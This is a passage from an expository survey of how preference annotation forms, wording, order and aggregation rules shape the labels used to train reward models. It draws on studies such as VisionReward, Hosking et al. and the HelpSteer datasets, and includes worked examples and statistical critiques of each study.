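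A model trained on these annotations predicted implausible regions much better than mismatched ones. Its correlation with the human heatmaps was 0.56 for implausibility and only 0.21 for mismatches. Liang and colleagues suggest that the labels for mismatches were noisier, partly because it is unclear how to mark something that is absent. If a prompt asks for a snake on a mushroom and there is no mushroom, annotators may click on the snake, the ground or nothing. Clicking on the word "mushroom" in the prompt avoids this problem. But the model was also poor at predicting which words annotators had marked. It found only about a third of them, and about 60% of the words it picked were right.

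The evidence that these annotations improve a generator is stronger for the scores than for the marks. Liang and colleagues had an image generator called Muse produce eight images for each of 12,564 prompts. They kept the image with the highest predicted score for each prompt, provided it passed a threshold, and trained Muse further on those images. Six annotators then compared the plausibility of images made before and after this training for 100 other prompts. They preferred the new version in 52% of comparisons and the old one in 17%, and saw little difference in the rest. For the heatmaps, the researchers show examples in which Muse redrew only the regions predicted to be faulty. An overall score couldn't guide such repairs, but a handful of examples doesn't establish how often they work.

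### Breaking a preference into yes/no questions

*VisionReward* asks 61 yes/no questions about each image instead of locating faults. Xu and colleagues grouped the questions into five dimensions with 18 finer aspects. Fidelity has 25 questions, while alignment with the prompt has only one.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, learns to answer the questions. Xu and colleagues trained it on roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers to each question to stop it from giving the most common answer every time.

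Let $x_i$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ is yes and 0 if it is no. The reward is a weighted sum of the answers, $R = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and logistic regression on human comparisons finds the weights:

$$P(\text{P beats Q}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\big(x_i^{P} - x_i^{Q}\big)\Big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a score that people can take apart. Here are four invented questions about two images:

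| Question | Weight | Image P | Image Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the hands recognisable? | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Are the hands free of serious faults? | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Are the hands perfect? | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| Is the image well composed? | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The gap of 0.3 gives P a 57% chance of winning, and the table shows that P's composition outweighs a small flaw in its hands. Turning the annotators' grades into separate questions also lets each step between grades have its own weight. In this example, making unrecognisable hands recognisable matters twelve times as much as making good hands perfect, whereas a single score for hands with one weight would treat all steps equally. One limitation of the weighted sum is that a flawed hand lowers the score by the same amount in a close-up portrait as in a distant crowd.

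Asking detailed questions does not seem to reduce accuracy, but it adds little for images. On HPDv2, a dataset of image preferences, VisionReward predicted 81.7% of human choices, while the best model without such questions predicted 83.5%. On Xu and colleagues' own image test, VisionReward led 59.5% to 57.6%, but the test had at most 500 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance. The advantage was much clearer for six-second videos, at 72.1% against 62.5%.

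Scoring each dimension separately also reveals trade-offs that a total score hides. Xu and colleagues used VisionReward to select pairs for training a video generator. When they selected pairs by total score, the winner was worse than the loser on at least one dimension in about 28% of them. Training on pairs chosen this way raised the total but made the videos less dynamic and slightly worse at matching their prompts. They then kept only pairs in which the winner was at least as good on every dimension. Training on those pairs improved the match with the prompt, and the videos lost less movement. VisionReward itself produced these scores, so they don't show whether viewers would have noticed the difference.

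### Which errors annotators should report

Annotators also need to know how serious a fault must be before they report it. For each pair of answers to a prompt with images, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) asked whether the first answer is correct, whether the second is correct, and which is better. If only one answer is correct, the pair tests whether a reward model recognises correctness. If both are correct or both are wrong, it tests preference alone. A comparison without the yes/no questions would mix these two kinds of pairs.

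In early trials, annotators often disagreed. Some reported doubtful problems, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture did not show which. Others had to decide whether "this is a photo of a person" counts as correct when the prompt asks for a long description. Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to look for major errors and omissions, and explained what a major error is in image recognition, reasoning and factual knowledge. Under these instructions, the uncertain liquid no longer counts against an answer, but a one-line reply to a request for a long description does.

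The share of correctness questions on which all three annotators agreed rose from 61% to 75%. When three people answer yes or no and are not unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement between two annotators rose from (1 + 2 × 0.61)/3 ≈ 74% to (1 + 2 × 0.75)/3 ≈ 83%. For comparisons, the share without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. The researchers name the focus on major errors and omissions as a key improvement, but they refined several parts of the instructions, so the trials were not a controlled experiment. With this focus, "correct" now includes answers with small mistakes, so a project whose reward model should penalise small mistakes needs another box for them.

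Yasunaga and colleagues also had experts check the reasoning behind correct final answers to knowledge and mathematics questions. They removed 40% of these samples because the reasoning was flawed. A checkbox for wrong final answers would not have caught any of them. The experts earned $250 an hour, which helps explain why few projects check reasoning this closely.

### Whether annotators notice the errors

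An empty error box can mean that the answer is sound or that the annotator overlooked a fault. Hosking and colleagues tested how much the tone of an answer affects whether annotators overlook its faults. They used 1,500 answers from five language models, which were asked to answer how-to questions, summarise news articles and write product descriptions. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others authoritative, and varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for seven kinds of error, and separate groups rated overall quality and tone. The researchers carefully annotated 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

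The table gives the percentage of answers with each error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | False claims: crowdworkers | False claims: researchers | Misrepresents the request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
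| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers under every instruction, and the gap was widest for authoritative answers. Crowdworkers marked false claims about three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, while the researchers found them half as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' error checkboxes would learn to give higher scores to authoritative answers, even though they were less accurate.

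The researchers had only about 60 answers per instruction, so each percentage could be off by around ten points, and they acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed the content of the answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be false, which explains why they contained fewer errors but not why crowdworkers reported more errors in them.

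Lack of time probably contributed. The form told crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They were paid £0.60 per pair and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. They had to answer seven questions about each of two answers, which left at most 12 seconds per question, including reading time.

The rule for combining answers may have hidden further errors. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues took the most common of four annotators' answers and counted ties as half, and they used a similar set-up here. Suppose each annotator notices a false claim 30% of the time, independently of the others. Three or four of them notice it in 8.4% of cases and exactly two in 26.5%. With ties counted as half, the recorded rate is about 22%. For errors that are hard to spot, it makes more sense to treat a single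 tick as a reason to check the output than to let the other annotators outvote it.

The earlier experiment also showed that annotators' general opinion of an answer influences which error boxes they tick. The researchers included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant, but no more likely to contain false claims or contradict themselves than other answers from the same model. Annotators still ticked both errors more often. Overall scores also depended more on an answer's errors among people who had just checked for them than among people who had not.

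Overall scores reflect false claims only weakly, so leaving out the checkboxes would not solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each error lowered the scores and found that refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while false claims had a much smaller one. Assertive answers also tended to get higher scores (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues cite similar evidence from Kabir and colleagues (2023), who found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

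Hosking and colleagues recommend trained and well-motivated annotators, or several annotators per item with careful aggregation. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for false claims. These figures suggest spending more of the money on false claims, which need annotators with the time and knowledge to look them up. Crowdworkers can tick a box for refusal reliably and cheaply.

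## How wording, order and interface change the labels

An annotation form can measure a preference the annotator already has, or it can help create the preference it records. Suppose a chatbot drafts two emails declining a wedding invitation, one long and warm, the other short and polite. An annotator who has always disliked gushing emails will probably choose the short one whatever the form looks like. An annotator who has never thought about the matter may choose the warm email if the question mentions kindness and the short one if it mentions clarity.

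Reward modelling usually assumes that annotators have a preference and that their answers record it with some random error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of research on surveys and decisions that gives reason to doubt this. Converse (1964) found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found that people may choose one option over another yet assign a higher value to the other. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) showed that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost. Ghafouri and colleagues still expect annotators to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but doubt that they do on unfamiliar or value-laden questions.

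A researcher can test the two views by giving the same people the same items on two forms. Here are three invented outcomes for the emails:

| Annotators have | Chose the warm email, form 1 | Chose the warm email, form 2 | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable preference, with occasional slips | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| A preference that depends on the form | 70% | 45% | 35% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |

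Annotators' random slips cancel out, so more data reduces their effect. But when the preference depends on the form, annotators switch mostly in one direction, with 30% switching from the warm email to the short one and only 5% switching the other way. A developer who used only form 1 would never notice this effect, however many annotators took part.

Unstable answers may still be useful. If an annotator prefers the short email on three forms out of four, a Bradley-Terry model can represent that weak preference as a probability of 0.75. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the annotator is weighing real considerations differently each time. They object when the answers depend on wording or order, because a reward model should not learn those effects, and when the annotator has no preference to record.

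### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. They sorted the answers into four categories:

| Category | What happened | Answer that one annotator scored more than once | Scores | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but had to respond | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" after "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
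| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the questions |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 | Train on it |

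They began with 136 pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored at least 15 points apart. In 70 of these pairs, the prompts matched but the responses differed, so different scores could be reasonable. After also requiring the same model, they had 44 cases, with an average score difference of 35 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

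The classification is less solid than the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. But they had used the type of content to decide the category, so much of this pattern follows from their method. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can produce the same scores as a very unstable constructed preference.

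The filter also didn't require the conversation before the prompt to be the same. In one case, a user asks whether the chatbot wants to change the topic, and the model's "yes" got scores of 90 and 59. The quality of that reply depends on what they had been discussing. The "Hello" scores are harder to explain this way, though the annotator may have been scoring the conversation as a whole.

The 44 cases can't show how common such inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader figures are hard to reconcile. In the main analysis, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%), but in an appendix they did so in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The larger set probably includes many different responses to the same prompt, which ought to get different scores.

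### Rephrased prompts in PluriHarms

PluriHarms is a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The task is related to preference annotation, but nobody compares or rates outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that up to 100 annotators had rated. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, one prompt should count as more harmful, for instance because it asks for more graphic detail.

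| Verdict | Equivalent prompts | One prompt should be more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Scores within 15 points: 70.8% | Right order, by more than 15 points: 27.0% |
| Marginal | 16 to 30 points apart: 12.5% | Scores within 15 points: 65.1% |
| Inconsistent | More than 30 points apart: 16.7% | Wrong order, by more than 15 points: 7.9% |

The definitions in the right-hand column come from the paper's appendix. The main text words them differently, but the published average scores match only the appendix definitions. The large size of the marginal group is not worrying, since someone who gives the maximum score to two descriptions of cruelty to a cat falls into it.

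For the equivalent prompts, the averages are more informative than the thresholds:

| Equivalent pair | Average, version A | Average, version B | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The average score for the reactor pair fell by 15 points from version A to version B, which could be an effect of wording. But version A asks how to ignore alarms and version B asks how to maximise power output, so some annotators may have thought B less dangerous. With the app, many annotators changed their scores a lot but the average hardly moved, which could be ordinary noise. PluriHarms doesn't repeat any prompts, so we can't tell how much the scores would have differed with identical wording.

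Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how inconsistent each annotator was within a type of harm, dividing the variance of the annotator's scores for that type by the variance expected for a random set of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the other half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But distinguishing mild from severe prompts of the same type also raises an annotator's ratio, so a low ratio can reflect a blanket judgement as easily as a stable one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent annotators would improve a reward model.

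### One labelling task on five forms

An experiment that assigns people to forms at random gives firmer evidence than data collected for another purpose. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. This too is a neighbouring task. Each annotator used one of five forms, and three people labelled every tweet on each form:

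| Form | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

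All the forms used the same definitions and tweets, but annotators using form D applied a quarter more hate speech labels than those using form A. In D and E, annotators applied each label less often when it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when the hate speech question came first and in 39.3% when it came second.

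Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each form. The models trained on form A were the worst at recognising offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2% against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, the range was 68.1% to 70.4%. The models did not do best on test labels from their own form, as would be expected if each form had measured a different idea of hate speech. This suggests that the forms mainly changed how readily people applied a label.

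This matters for error checkboxes, which usually share a screen, as in form A. Separate yes/no questions might well produce more reports of errors. Kern and colleagues had no correct labels to compare with, so their results don't show whether these reports would be more accurate.

The items an annotator has just seen can also affect a label. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined three crowdsourced datasets and found that a label depends partly on the one before it. A poor item can raise or lower the score of the next. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that annotators' judgements change with the order of the items. Neither study used preference data, but ratings of chatbot answers seem open to the same effect. For example, an annotator may give a mediocre email 5 out of 7 after three dreadful ones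 but 3 after three excellent ones. Comparisons between two emails should be less affected, because both follow the same earlier items.

### Ratings that contradict comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, did test preference data. One group of 13 people rated 1,000 chatbot answers individually from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call them equal. For each form, Bansal and colleagues combined three people's judgements:

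| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: A better | Comparison: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: A higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: B higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two forms gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. Given how often each option occurs, chance would produce 33% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is 0.11. But most of the mismatches involve a tie on one form and a winner on the other. The two forms produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs.

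It is unclear how much of this the form caused, because different people used each form. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth annotator's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table above by the same rule gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so ratings matched comparisons about as well as one annotator's comparisons matched those of three others. Two groups of three using the same form would probably agree somewhat better, so the form may still have had an effect, but a smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

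GPT-3.5-Turbo produced both kinds of label for 42,000 pairs, and the two matched only 42% of the time. Because the same model gave both labels, differences between annotators can't explain the mismatch. This is good evidence that the annotation form affects this model's labels, and weaker evidence that it affects human labels.

Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators for their reasons in a few cases and concluded that people attend to different qualities on different forms. It is unclear which form leads people to favour denser answers. The paper's summary mentions people who rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy in comparisons, while in one of its examples annotators favoured the denser answer in the comparison and penalised it in the ratings.

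The form matters again when people test the finished system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers by a language model to each of 553 prompts, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the share of wins, in percentage points:

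| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparison | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

A developer who tested by comparison would choose the reward model trained on comparisons, but testing by rating would show no real difference, since a gap of 0.7 points on 553 prompts is too small to be meaningful. ImageReward's form would have hidden such conflicts between ratings and rankings, because it rejects rankings that contradict the ratings.

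### Training people to fit the preference model

If the form shapes the answers anyway, a designer could shape them on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with short clips of a vehicle moving around a map. The vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Learning from people's choices between clips requires an assumption about how they choose. The most common one is that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Another is that they prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the moves fall short of the best possible ones:

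$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum r + V^*(\text{end})\Big).$$

Here $\sum r$ is the reward during the clip, and $V^*$ is the most that the vehicle can still earn from a position. Suppose the goal is four moves away, so that $V^*(\text{start})$ is 50 − 4 = 46, and compare two invented clips of two moves:

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Most it can still earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
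| Drives towards the goal | −2 | 48 | 0 |
| Drives away and collects two coins | 0 | 44 | 2 |

Someone who judges by reward prefers the coins, while someone who judges by regret prefers the drive towards the goal. If people judge by regret but the algorithm treats their choices as judgments of reward, it must infer that coins are bad.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people's choices follow a chosen model of preference. Showing people the reward or regret of each clip worked well for both models, but in practice, calculating these numbers requires already knowing the reward function. Training people to follow a model also worked well, but when they had to apply the training in a new setting, their choices no longer followed one of the models at all, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. Changing only the question had significant effects for some models in some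 settings. The experiments used sequential tasks rather than chatbot answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the models mostly coincide when people judge a single answer, and they expect their method to help more with longer tasks.

Such training improves measurement when annotators want the same outcome but interpret the question differently. For example, annotators may all want the vehicle to reach the goal, but some judge the points it collects while others judge its driving. Instructing them all to judge the driving removes the misunderstanding. The researchers could check this in their experiments because they had set the reward function themselves.

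Better agreement or a lower training loss can't justify an intervention when the true reward function is unknown, as it is for emails declining a wedding invitation. An instruction to prefer the longer email would raise agreement and make the data easier to predict, but the reward model would just learn the instruction. HelpSteer3-Preference has a milder rule, to slightly prefer the shorter of two equally good answers, which creates a winner where the annotator saw none. The designer needs evidence from outside the form, such as whether the reward model predicts which email people actually send. Even untrained annotators may adjust their answers to what they think the developer needs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would teach an AI system.

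### Two vendors and two distributions

Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, annotated HelpSteer3-Preference using the same scale, but only the labels from Translated, which handled the multilingual prompts, cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more strongly, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

The prompt sources somewhat favour the vendor explanation. Code and Multilingual both drew on ShareGPT, a collection that ends in April 2023, yet only Multilingual peaks near zero. This evidence is not decisive, because Wang and colleagues point out that chatbots of that period were especially weak in languages other than English, so users may have kept their multilingual requests simple.

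The rule for combining answers could also contribute to the peak. No annotator could choose zero, so a zero in the data always comes from annotators who disagreed about which response was better. For example, judgements of −1, 1 and 1 have an average of 0.33, which rounds to 0. Agreement was lowest in Multilingual, with a weighted kappa of 0.857 against about 0.895 elsewhere. Part of the peak may come from disagreement rather than caution, and looking at the individual judgements before averaging would show whether it does.

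The difference affects training too, because Wang and colleagues leave out pairs with a zero. To find its cause, they could have given the same few hundred pairs to both vendors. If the difference persisted, the prompts could not explain it.

### Checks on a form

Repeating items is the cheapest way to check whether annotators label consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. At $0.50 per annotation, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 annotations raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

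Their minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator is rather low. If an annotator gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, their true match rate could easily lie anywhere between 60% and 90%. With 80 matches in 100 repeats, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. If an annotator has a usual choice for each pair and departs from it with probability $e$, the two answers match with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so a match rate of 80% means that the annotator departs from their usual choice about 11% of the time. An annotator who answers at random would still match half the time, and one who always picks the longer email would match every time.

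The form should show the two outputs in random order and record which came first, so that researchers can detect any effect of position. *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for evaluating translations, shuffles the order of the models for each document by default. In HelpSteer3-Preference's Code subset, the average preference is −0.128, a slight lean towards the first answer. With 8,857 items, that is about six standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues note that annotators may favour the first position, or that better models may have appeared there more often. Showing each pair in both orders to different people would separate the two explanations. The order of the items should also vary between annotators, so that they don't all judge an answer just after seeing the same bad one.

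To test wording or layout with a split form, the designer randomly assigns annotators to two versions and compares the results, as Kern and colleagues did. The versions must differ only in the wording or layout being tested. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a pair, but reject "accurate" and "accurate and complete" because the second question adds a criterion. Detecting a small effect takes many judgements. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 70% to 65%, each version needs about 1,400 independent judgements, and more if each annotator contributes many.

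A pilot is too small for that, but it can uncover problems that consistency checks would miss. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and both may answer consistently for months. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria and reached their judgements. These interviews are best done before the main collection starts, when rewording a question requires only another pilot.

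## Annotator error, unclear prompts and real disagreement

Annotators who are each perfectly consistent can still contradict one another. Suppose five people judge a pair of answers to each of these invented prompts, and every time four choose answer A and one chooses answer B:

| Prompt | Answer A | Answer B | Cause of the conflict | What the reward model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney | A mistake: one annotator believes it is Sydney | A is better |
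| How do I make chips? | Fried potato sticks | Thin, crunchy slices | An unclear prompt: one annotator is American | It depends on which chips the user means |
| Write a toast for my brother's wedding | Funny | Sentimental | A difference in what people want | Most people prefer A, but some prefer B |

Each case is recorded as four votes for A and one for B. More annotators wouldn't help, because 800 votes to 200 would be just as ambiguous, but more information would. If the user had asked for potato sticks, the disagreement over the chips would disappear, while the one over the toast would remain. Showing the same annotator a pair again would correct a misclick, but someone who believes that Sydney is the capital would choose B again, and so would someone who loves sentimental toasts. To tell a mistaken belief from a preference, somebody has to check the facts or ask the annotator for a reason.

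### Ten causes of divided preferences

Preference datasets often publish one combined label per pair, which hides such conflicts. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer, and the researchers assumed that each annotator preferred the answer they had scored higher. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

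Zhang and colleagues studied 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes in four classes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to test the scheme. Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6 on both when their lists of causes had to match exactly. The last column of this table is an assessment based on the kinds of flags described earlier:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Prompt flag that could have caught it |
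|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Unclear intent |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% | None |
| | Format | 20% | 32% | None |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | None |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% | None |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Unsafe request |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Beyond the model's abilities |
| | One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% | Often unsafe request |
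| | Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% | Often unsafe request |
| Errors | Invented facts and other faults in an answer | 14% | 24% | None; an error checkbox might |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can be counted under several causes. They also come from small samples. With 100 pairs, a share of 20% could be off by about eight percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most divided preferences reflect individual taste and not annotator error, but they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers instead of asking the annotators. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. The obvious explanation for a split is length, but an annotator might also have rejected the long answer because of a false claim that the others overlooked. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study often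 overlooked such errors. The Errors class doesn't measure annotators' mistakes, because it covers faults in the answers, which some annotators miss and others notice but consider minor. No class identifies annotators who clicked on the wrong answer by accident.

### What a prompt flag could have caught

A flag for unclear intent could have caught about a fifth of the divided pairs, but only with the right wording. For example, the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program) is underspecified. One answer is written as a server introducing itself, and the other imitates the program's command line. Under ImageReward's rule, annotators tick the box only if no reasonable output comes to mind. They would not flag this prompt, because each annotator can easily imagine one reasonable answer and may never think of the other.

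Seeing the two answers reveals the second reading of the prompt, so it makes sense to ask the annotator about the prompt both before and after they see the answers. The first question gets a reading that the answers haven't influenced. The second can be a question such as "Do these answers respond to different requests?"

Flags for unsafe requests might have removed many of MultiPref's conflicts over refusals. HelpSteer2 had no conflicts in the Safety or "both answers refuse" rows, and *HelpSteer2* reports that its guidelines told annotators to flag unsafe content. This suggests that the flags helped, but MultiPref also started with more unsafe requests because some of its prompts came from a dataset about harmlessness.

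A flag for prompts that don't specify a response style would not help much. Hardly any user says how long an answer should be or whether it should have headings, so the flag would apply to nearly every prompt.

### How reward models treat divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give the two answers in a divided pair similar scores. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's vote as a separate example. The table shows the average probability that a model gave to the answer it preferred, on pairs it had not seen in training:

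| Test pairs | MultiPref: majority labels | MultiPref: every vote | HelpSteer2: majority labels | HelpSteer2: every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Divided | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on divided pairs as on pairs with an agreed winner, and on HelpSteer2 they were only slightly less confident. Training on every vote made the models less confident on all kinds of pairs but did little to distinguish the divided ones from the rest. The models gave smaller gaps to ties, so they can detect when two answers are equally good, but they fail to detect when people will strongly prefer opposite answers.

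A chatbot trained with such a reward model learns to please one side. If most annotators like long answers about necklaces, the chatbot gets a clear reward for length, even though many users prefer short ones.

### A three-to-two split recorded as a clear win

The rule for combining judgements can remove a conflict before training starts. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgements, dropped the pair if these differed by more than 2, and rounded the average. Here is what the rule does to three invented pairs:

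| All judgements | Judgements kept | Recorded preference | Rounded average of all judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2: the second answer is better | 0 |
| −3, −3, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2: the second answer is better | 0 |
| −2, −2, 2, 2 | None | Pair dropped | 0 |

In the top row, two of five annotators chose the first answer, yet the dataset records a clear preference for the second. With all five votes, the reward model would learn a probability of only 0.6 that the second answer is preferred. In the middle row, two annotators thought the first answer was much better, but the three remaining judgements are unanimous. In the bottom row, a judgement of 2 from one more annotator would turn the dropped pair into a unanimous win for the second answer, and a judgement of −2 would turn it into a unanimous win for the first.

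### Agreement after filtering

The weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference overstates how well the original annotators agreed, because it was calculated on filtered data. Suppose five annotators each toss a coin for every pair and answer −2 or 2. At least three of them always match, so the filtering rule keeps three identical judgements. Kappa for the filtered data is then a perfect 1, although every label is random.

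Real annotators do much better than coins, but the effect is still large. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used the same scale and the same basic rule on an earlier dataset and published the figures before and after:

| Data | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All judgements | 0.489 |
| Three closest judgements, without pairs whose judgements differ by more than 2 | 0.843 |
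| The same, without pairs whose average rounds to 0 | 0.878 |

So most of the agreement above 0.489 came from removing disagreement. The raw figure for HelpSteer3-Preference can't be estimated from 0.890, though it may be higher than 0.489 because the annotators and prompts were different.

*HelpSteer2* used a similar process for its ratings. Three annotators rated each answer, and two more were added if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The average of 3.41 annotators implies that this happened for about a fifth of the samples. Adding annotators to disputed samples is a sensible use of money, but only the three closest ratings were kept, so each added rating also makes a disputed sample more likely to look undisputed. The vendor also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

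### The case for clean labels

Wang and colleagues write that a large spread in HelpSteer3-Preference suggests either an overly subjective task or annotators who missed something important, so a discarded judgement was not necessarily wrong. *HelpSteer2* also acknowledges that differences can come from individual preferences, and presents its 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

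The argument for filtering out pairs without a clear preference is that a reward model needs a clear signal. If the developer cannot tell with confidence which answer people prefer, training on the pair may teach the model a preference that depends on who happened to annotate it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues dropped 10% of tasks because the annotators' ratings were too spread out. They then dropped 22% of the remaining pairs because the average rating rounded to 0, which left about 70% of the original tasks for training.

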